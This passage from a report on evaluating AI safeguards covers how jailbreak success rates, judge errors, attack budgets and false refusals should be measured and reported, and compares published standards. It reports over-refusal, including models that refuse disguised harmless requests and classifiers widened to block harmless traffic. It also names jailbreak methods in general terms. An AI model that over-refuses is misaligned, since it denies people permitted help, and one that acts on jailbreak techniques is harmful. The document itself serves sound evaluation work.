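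A robustness claim fails the second requirement when the judge is poor or the prompts are harmless. Precise measurement alone doesn't prevent this. If testers defined an undesirable reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus", they could measure the rate of undesirable replies almost perfectly, but that rate would have nothing to do with safety.

The paper ends with four recommendations for anyone who wants to compare success rates:

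1. Define what the test is meant to measure, for example with a threat model of this kind.
2. Define the probabilities precisely, and check that comparing them would support the intended conclusion.
3. Check that a model that answers the test prompts really would meet the success criterion.
4. Report the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method, and correct for its errors if they differ much.

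These recommendations apply to measurements. A tester who reports one working attack does not need to give a success rate, but a claim of robustness is based on attacks that failed, so it needs more documentation.

### Ten things to report

Each way in which a figure can mislead points to something that testers should have reported.

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, system prompt, filters, reasoning mode, sampling settings and date |
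| Behaviors | The number of requests, how the testers chose them and which policy each one violates |
| Attacker's position | Access to the model and knowledge of the defense |
| Budget | Attempts, turns, calls to the target and to other models, hours and money |
| Adaptation | Whether the attacker changed the attack to suit the defense or the replies |
| Combining rule | Whether the rate is a share of attempts or of behaviors, and how many attempts each behavior got |
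| Judge | The success criterion, the judge's version, and both of its error rates for each system |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, and the variation between complete runs |
| False refusals | The share of harmless requests that the same configuration declined |
| Stopping and failures | When an attack ended, and how the testers counted failed attacks and technical errors |

Nguyen and colleagues published a longer list, which would let another researcher repeat an evaluation. They don't claim to have every item on it for their own experiments.

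All the figures in a claim should describe the same configuration. In Anthropic's 2025 abstract, the hours of red teaming and the refusal figure describe different ones. A claim should also state which version of the attack was used. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues corrected an error in the code of one attack and reran one condition twice. The attack succeeded on 61 and 59 of 100 behaviors, compared with 67 before the correction. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but readers can judge that only because the paper reports all three numbers.

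The choice of behaviors limits how far a result applies to other requests. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values in their own forecasts are specific to one attack, model, judge and list of requests, and that a different list could change them.

An attacker's budget usually has to be stated with more than one number. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks at equal numbers of calls to the target model. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of HarmBench behaviors within five calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. ReNeLLM needed only about four calls to the target on average, but it made many calls to a separate attacker model to prepare them. The paper reports the two kinds of call separately. Calls to the target can get an account banned, but calls to a model on the attacker's own computer can't, and a single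 total for computation would hide this difference.

A claim that gives a price also has to state how the attacker spends the money, because the price depends on it. *AI Security Leaderboard* gives one set of prices for an attacker who tries each candidate on a few requests first and another for an attacker who runs the full test on every candidate. For conversations, *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) limits the number of strategies and the number of turns per strategy, and multiplying the two limits gives the most messages an attacker could send.

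A count of attempts may also need an explanation of which attempts it includes. In Anthropic's later tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted a participant's queries only if the classifiers refused more than 5% of them. The threshold was meant to exclude people who were using their access for something else, but it could also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifiers.

The judge's error rates should come from the kind of replies it scores in the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reports that its judge missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates held for every reply, even a perfectly safe model would have 37.9% of its replies flagged as unsafe. Yet the average flagged rate across eight open models was 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks.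 The 859 replies with human labels were probably much harder to classify than most replies in the benchmark. The published error rates are still useful because they show that the absolute results are uncertain, but readers can't use them to correct those results.

The average number of calls or amount of time an attack takes can vary severalfold depending on the stopping rule and how failures are counted. In *Fair ASR*, an attack called AutoDAN made 77.6 calls on average against Llama-3.1-8B, with each failed attack counted as the full 100 calls. It succeeded on 29.5% of behaviors, so its successful attacks must have averaged about 24 calls. The average times that Li and colleagues reported for human testers exclude failures, so the two averages aren't comparable. Testers should also explain how they handled technical errors. Zhang and colleagues decided in advance to count any unreadable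 verdict from the judge as a failed attack, although none occurred in the results they reported.

A robustness score reported without a false refusal rate favors models that refuse too much. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe". Three of their eight models gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain form. These models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, harmless or not, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests. To find out which, testers would have to send harmless requests in the same disguises. A sample of ordinary traffic probably contains too few such prompts to show whether a model refuses them.

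### Zero successes on 240 prompts

Uncertainty is easy to overlook when a test records no successes, because 0% looks exact. Suppose that a tester sends 240 harmful prompts once each and none succeeds. If the average chance of success were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^240. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/240) ≈ 1.2%

Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the one-attempt rate, ASR@1, is below about 1.2%. Some researchers use a stricter convention that allows for error in both directions. For zero successes on 100 behaviors, Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit of 3.6%, while the formula above gives 3.0%. A report should state which convention it uses.

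An attacker who can make 100 attempts has much better odds. If every behavior had a 1.2% chance of success per attempt, and the attempts were independent, the attacker would succeed on

1 − (1 − 0.0124)^100 ≈ 71%

of behaviors. Uneven vulnerability would lower that figure, and the test can't show how uneven it is, so a clean result on 240 prompts is compatible with anything from 0% to 71% at 100 attempts.

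Nguyen and colleagues found a jump of this kind in practice. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B once each, without a jailbreak, and none of their three judges recorded a success. Then they collected 100 replies to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. The strictest judge counted a success on 50% of the requests, and one person who read the replies informally put the figure at about 42%. The other two judges gave 80% and 100%, partly because they counted incoherent replies as successes.

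A tester would need about 5,800 attempts without a success to bring the upper bound at 100 attempts down to 5%. These could be single attempts at 5,800 requests or 100 attempts at each of 59 requests. If 100 attempts at each of the original 240 requests all failed, the bound would fall to 1.2%.

These bounds assume that the requests are a random sample of those that matter and that the judge misses nothing. They also apply only to the kind of attack tested. For example, no confidence interval around CYGNET's 0% under automated attack could have predicted how often human testers would succeed.

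### Rewriting "0% attack success"

A developer who had run only the test on 240 prompts might announce a "0% attack success rate". With invented details, a claim limited to what the test showed could read as follows:

> In June 2026, testers sent 240 requests from HarmBench to version 2.1 of the model, with its standard system prompt and input filter, at temperature 1. They sent each request once, exactly as written, with no follow-up messages and no adaptation to the model or the filter. Every request received a reply. HarmBench's classifier found no successful attacks, and neither did two people who read all 240 replies. If these requests were a random sample of the misuse that matters, the success rate for a single plain request would be below 1.2%, with 95% confidence. The same configuration refused 31 of 1,000 harmless requests. The test does not measure how well the system resists people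 who try to get around a refusal.

This version is less impressive, but a customer could act on it. For example, a customer who expects persistent attackers would know to ask for another test.

Having people read every reply also removes the need to know how many real successes the judge misses, which testers can't measure on a model that has produced none. They can check 240 replies by hand, but checking 24,000 would be impractical.

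To claim resistance to persistent attackers, the developer would have to name the attacks, describe how the testers adapted them, and report success rates for several numbers of attempts, such as one, ten and 100. Nguyen and colleagues recommend also trying the unmodified requests the same number of times. Otherwise, readers can't tell how much of an attack's success comes from repetition.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers or costs too much

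Reporting most of the ten fields is unlikely to help attackers, though developers may object that so much detail would. An attacker gains little from learning that a test allowed 100 attempts per behavior, or that the judge missed 5% of successes. The danger comes from publishing working prompts, attack code and detailed results that show where a particular system is weak.

Maple and colleagues divide their material into tiers. They publish their scoring rules, the judge's error rates, each system's overall result, and results by type of harm averaged over all systems. They withhold the attack prompts, the code and the judge's exact configuration, but keep complete records for authorized auditors and researchers. Publishing the withheld material would also let developers train a model on the prompts, or tune it to the judge, without making it any safer.

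Maple and colleagues decided what to publish by considering the worst realistic harm, since nobody can take back a published result. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages over all systems. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised them that results for each system would help organizations that respond to such abuse. They plan to release those results once they can attach margins of error, which they can't do with the current judge.

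Under tiered disclosure, readers can't see some of the evidence and have to trust whoever holds the records. So far, one member organization has reviewed the attack code. One of the paper's authors works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight systems are Google models, so a reviewer from outside the consortium would be more convincing. That reviewer should be able to rerun a sample of the attacks and reread a sample of the replies, because checking the paperwork would not reveal a weak attack or a mistaken judge.

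The objection that this reporting takes too much work is stronger for some items than for others. Testers already have to choose a system, a list of requests, a stopping rule and a judge, and writing these choices down takes little time. Recording every attempt is also easy if testers do it from the start. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't repair a flawed comparison later without such records, and they had to run new experiments for their own case study.

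Many attempts, repeated runs, human labels and adaptive attacks are expensive. Each condition in *Depth, Not Breadth* took 10,000 replies, and those experiments mostly used small open models. A team that can't afford this can make a smaller claim. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat their full experiment, so they describe the differences they observed without calling them statistically significant. A developer with a small budget could likewise state that its reported rate is for one attempt and make no claim about persistent attackers.

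## Published standards and what developers report

Public bodies, nonprofits and industry groups have all written guidance on testing safeguards, but developers have no common standard. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, says that developers increasingly rely on safeguards but have no agreed way to judge whether the safeguards work, how they compare between models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

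In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which sets out five steps for developers. The same year, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which covers everything from planning a model to reporting incidents. In July 2026, FAR.AI issued a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with its *AI Security Leaderboard*. Later that year, the Frontier Model Forum released a framework for grading jailbreaks. The Forum is an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Business Standard.

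| Document | Issued by | Purpose | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards | AISI (UK) | Planning, testing and justifying safeguards | No |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | U.S. AI Safety Institute | Managing misuse risk throughout a model's life | No |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter | European Union | Managing severe risks from the most capable models | Companies choose whether to sign, but binding law stands behind it |
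| Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 | MLCommons | Comparing replies to plain requests and to jailbreaks | No |
| Minimal Standard for Safeguards 1.0 | FAR.AI | Setting a floor for resistance to common attacks | No |
| Jailbreak severity framework 1.0 | Frontier Model Forum | Grading one jailbreak at a time | No |

A company that signs the EU's code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but doesn't set a number of attempts or turns. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the nonprofit METR, shows what an imaginary developer's policy might look like. METR drew mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, but warns that the example may not fully meet it.

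### What the guidance asks of testers

The British and American documents advise developers on how to organize their tests, while FAR.AI's standard comes with a test of its own.

| | AISI's five steps | U.S. draft | FAR.AI's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attacks | Optional: red-teaming, fixed prompts and automated attacks all count as evidence | Implied, since a red team pursues a goal, but not spelled out | Left out because of their cost |
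| Several turns | Not mentioned | Not specified for red teams | Only follow-up messages with fixed wording |
| Budget | Developers should name the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions | Developers should record time, resources and access, and compare them with a real attacker's | 1,500 combinations of techniques per model, with a cost in dollars |
| Outside testers | They should gather the evidence or assess it | Independence is one factor in choosing a red team | FAR.AI is itself the outside tester |
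| Error bars | Not mentioned | Not specified for red-team results | 95% intervals and error rates for the judge |

None of the three requires both adaptive attacks and error bars. MLCommons publishes its judge's error rates, but Maple and colleagues can't yet give error bars for their most sensitive results.

AISI first has the developer turn each rule for users into a requirement for the safeguards. If a usage policy forbids people to carry out cyberattacks with the model, for example, the safeguards must prevent them from being able to do so. This changes which evidence is relevant, because the requirement covers people who disguise their requests as well as those who ask plainly.

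The second step is a list of safeguards, which AISI divides by function. System safeguards, such as refusal training, stop a person who has access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as account bans, keep attackers out. Maintenance safeguards, such as a process for fixing new jailbreaks, keep the others effective over time. A static test measures only system safeguards, and only as they were on the day of the test.

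In the remaining steps, the developer collects evidence, plans regular retests, and writes a justification for the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. AISI recommends asking outsiders to criticize the justification and publishing it, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. The five steps alone would not rule out a justification based entirely on fixed prompts, but the full paper gives more detailed advice on each kind of evidence. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

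### Matching the red team to the attacker

The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to give the red team a defined goal, a measure of success and a reason to try hard. It also recommends that the team know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and that the developer state what information the team lacked. It suggests waiving the terms of service and legal liability for testers, who otherwise risk the same penalties as real attackers.

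Some goals are too dangerous to test directly, so the team may attempt a substitute task. The institute requires the substitute to be at least as easy as the real task. If it were harder, the team could fail at it while an attacker succeeded at the real task.

Developers should then compare the team's skill, resources and time with those of the attacker they are worried about. An appendix on chemical and biological weapons describes three attackers who don't work for a state: an organized violent group with some money and possibly access to facilities, a person with PhD-level expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Two people without specialist training working for a week might fairly represent the third attacker, but not the organized group.

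Few developers can hire a team for as long as a determined group might work. The institute's solution is to make the test easier, for example by giving testers extra access to the model or splitting a complex task into parts. This is sensible, but the developer then can't tell from the team's time how long an outsider would need, because nobody knows how many hours of ordinary access equal one hour with weaker safeguards.

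The draft also recommends testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside the finished product. The test without safeguards provides a baseline. If a red team can't get useful help from the unprotected model, its failure against the protected one is little evidence that the safeguards work.

Reporting is the weakest part of this guidance. Developers should describe the team, goal, access and time for each exercise, but they need only give a high-level summary of the results. They could satisfy that by writing "The red team did not succeed", without giving the number of attempts or a margin of error. The institute advises leaving a "margin of safety" between the risk the developer estimates before release and the real risk afterwards, partly because attackers will keep learning new ways around the safeguards. The margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate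 is less certain, but a developer who hasn't measured the uncertainty has little basis for choosing how large to make it.

### A standard that can only be failed

FAR.AI drew a narrower conclusion from its tests. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, a system that fails the Minimal Standard lacks state-of-the-art security, but one that meets it isn't necessarily secure. A system fails if any known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed kinds can reliably make it give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

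This is a sound use of a static test, since a fixed prompt that works is still a real attack.

FAR.AI counts an attack as static if the attacker never uses the target's replies to improve it, even if a language model wrote the attack. By this definition, the single persuasive rewrite in Franco's tests of the Claude models was static, while PAIR and TAP were adaptive. "Static" can therefore cover anything from a ten-year-old list of prompts to a prompt a capable model has just written, so developers who report a static result should say which kind of prompt they used.

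FAR.AI wrote new prompts based on the ideas behind published jailbreaks, because it expected developers to have blocked the original wording. That is also a reason to doubt that a high refusal rate on a well-known list of prompts shows resistance to attack.

The reasoning setting raises a similar problem, because models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest setting, which makes their failures stronger evidence of weakness. If they had resisted the attacks, the result would have been less convincing, because attackers can often choose a lower setting. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium setting in the first round, so their clean results do not depend on the highest one.

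FAR.AI's error bars account for chance in drawing the random combinations of techniques, but not for the choice of the 67 techniques or for mistakes by the judges. The error bars are Wilson intervals, which are standard for proportions. For the 63 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations on Grok 4.5, the range is about 5.0% to 8.0%. For the 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is about 1.1% to 2.8%. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two models is unlikely to be luck.

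The judges' mistakes matter most for the models that looked best. Two people independently labeled a fifth of the 600 replies that FAR.AI used to check its judges, and they mostly agreed. But 400 of the replies came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only 200 came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, against which attacks rarely succeeded. The sample therefore has too few successful attacks on Claude and GPT to estimate accurately how many the judges miss. The miss rates of 23.0% for Grok and 24.7% for Gemini may not apply to them.

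### Grading a jailbreak and measuring a system

The Frontier Model Forum's framework instead addresses how urgently a developer needs to fix a jailbreak once someone has found it. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the framework to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for flaws in ordinary software.

Version 1.0 covers cyber misuse and has four scores, each from 0 to 3:

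- Capability gain is what the jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has.
- Capability scope is how many kinds of attack it helps with.
- Ease of deployment is how little work it takes to use.
- Ease of discovery is how easily other people could find it.

The first two describe how serious the jailbreak is, and the last two describe how likely people are to use it. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating.

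Anthropic had earlier published a draft of a similar scale with its account of Claude Fable 5's safeguards. The draft adds up scores on almost the same four points to give a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

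Neither scale measures how well a system resists attack. Suppose testers spend 2,000 hours on system A and find one jailbreak, which provides expert help with many kinds of cyberattack. On system B, half of all first attempts succeed, but the model provides nothing that an attacker couldn't get from free software. The jailbreak of system A would get a high rating and the jailbreaks of system B would get a zero, although A is far harder to break.

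A jailbreak's severity can also change while the system stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw around the time it became public in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behavior would score zero.

This baseline also includes other companies' models. According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak provides no capability gain if an attacker could get equally good help from a less protected model. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it would be a bad way to judge a developer, because a complete failure of one company's safeguards would look harmless if a competitor's were already worse.

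Ease of discovery comes closest to robustness because it depends partly on how much work it takes to find an attack, but the two can still differ. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak gets the lowest discoverability score if it took months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Once someone publishes it, it gets the highest score, even though the work needed to find it the first time has not changed.

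Finally, people can grade only the jailbreaks they have found. A system with no severe jailbreaks on record may resist attack well, or testers may not have tried very hard to break it. A severity scale therefore can't replace a report of how hard testers tried.

The scales address a practical dispute between developers and outside researchers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, says that developers listen to these researchers but contest the severity of their findings, decide alone when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. According to the article, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier model developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. A shared scale would give both sides the same terms, although the companies that receive the reports also helped write it. The Forum is collecting comments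 until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic's account of Claude Fable 5 is detailed about what the safeguards should block. It sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk uses with a legitimate side, such as testing a company's defenses by breaking in. Anthropic blocks these until it can limit access to people it trusts.
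- Low-risk uses, such as scanning public systems, many of which should get through.
- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws, which the classifiers are not meant to block.

A tester could use these lists to choose behaviors and state which rule each one breaks. That would prevent some of the problems Chouldechova and colleagues found with supposedly harmful prompts.

The account is much vaguer about how well the safeguards work. The classifiers deliberately block some harmless and low-risk requests as a "safety margin", and Anthropic writes that for Fable 5, "we made this margin larger than for previous models". That statement includes no size for the increase, no share of harmless requests blocked, and no success rate under any attack. A larger margin would also raise the refusal rate on almost any fixed list of cyber requests, whether or not it made the system harder for a skilled attacker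 to get past.

FAR.AI describes its standard as a measure of "a minimal level of resilience against static attacks". That claim is well specified because it is limited to one kind of attack. Given the number of combinations, the pass marks and the judges' error rates, a reader can work out what a clean result does and doesn't rule out.

Developers' figures can also lose details when others repeat them. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. This is a static result from 2025, and the article doesn't name the model or the judge, or give the number of attempts per prompt. It also omits Anthropic's later bounties, in which people found universal jailbreaks for a version of the same design. The article describes new OpenAI classifiers that read a model's internal signals and can interrupt a reply,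 but it gives no success rate for them.

The two companies have published better evidence elsewhere. For each design in Anthropic's 2026 comparison, Cunningham and colleagues reported the number of attempts, the serious vulnerabilities people found, and the share of ordinary traffic refused. For OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues reported how often GPT-Red, which can revise its attacks, succeeded against GPT-5.6. But a customer can't use these figures to compare Claude with GPT, because they come from research papers about particular safeguards and each company chose its own attacks and definition of success.

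The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, reports in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approach. But it finds that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Without a threshold set in advance, a company can measure a 5% attack success rate and then decide that 5% is acceptable. The institute credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits.

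Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1, 2026, arguing that much of the data from developers' own tests remains private. According to iAfrica, the tracker's results show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A test with one attempt per prompt would not reveal this.

Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which also makes models. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts of interest. An Nvidia model came last in the tracker's prompt-injection results, so the partnership evidently didn't protect Nvidia there. Anyone can reuse the results, which makes them easier for others to check.

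### Whether to require more than static scores

Cost is the most obvious reason to keep using scores from fixed prompts. Even FAR.AI, whose purpose was to find weaknesses, put off adaptive attacks because of cost.

Tests that take little effort can also help show where a model is weak. In FAR.AI's results for Grok and Gemini, random combinations worked best in nearly the same domains as an expert's combinations did, with a correlation of 0.93. The expert mostly got more out of weaknesses that random search had already exposed. This is a good reason to run static tests first, although the evidence comes from ten pairs of model and domain, and the expert's attacks were also static.

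The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends a similar order for testing what a model is able to do. Developers can start with cheap automated tests and move to expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. A cheap test can be enough to rule out a dangerous ability, since a model that fails an easy task will probably fail a harder one. When testing a safeguard, a developer can stop if it fails a static test, since it will also fail against harder attacks. If it passes, the developer needs to keep testing, because a harder attack may still succeed.

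A rule that required developers to state their attacks, budget and error rates would apply to any method, so it would not go out of date the way a rule that named particular attacks could. This would address another argument against strict rules, that it is too early for them. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own group, called the field nascent in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) and described the measures its members use or study, along with their known limits.

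Developers may also want to keep details from attackers and competitors. AISI accepts that some information about safeguards is commercially sensitive and need not go to everyone involved. The U.S. draft recommends publishing as much as possible without making the safeguards ineffective. These are reasons to withhold prompts and the exact design of a filter, but they hardly apply to the number of attempts or the share of harmless requests refused.

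Critics of current practice object most to the lack of comparison between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that until now, developers have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. That shows whether the new model has improved, but not whether it is secure or how it compares with a rival. FAR.AI wants governments to use a shared minimum standard when they buy AI systems, and to focus their limited testing budgets on the models and domains that need the most scrutiny.

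The critics have the stronger argument when a developer claims that its safeguards prevent serious harm. An AISI expert needed about seven hours to find a universal jailbreak in one well-protected system, and even several weeks of this work would cost little compared with training a frontier model. For a minor update, or for requests where a failure would do little damage, a static score may be the only test worth paying for, but the developer should describe it as a check on plain or familiar requests. A government that required suppliers to meet FAR.AI's floor would have to be just as careful in describing what a pass shows, since a supplier could pass without facing an attacker who adapts to the model's replies.
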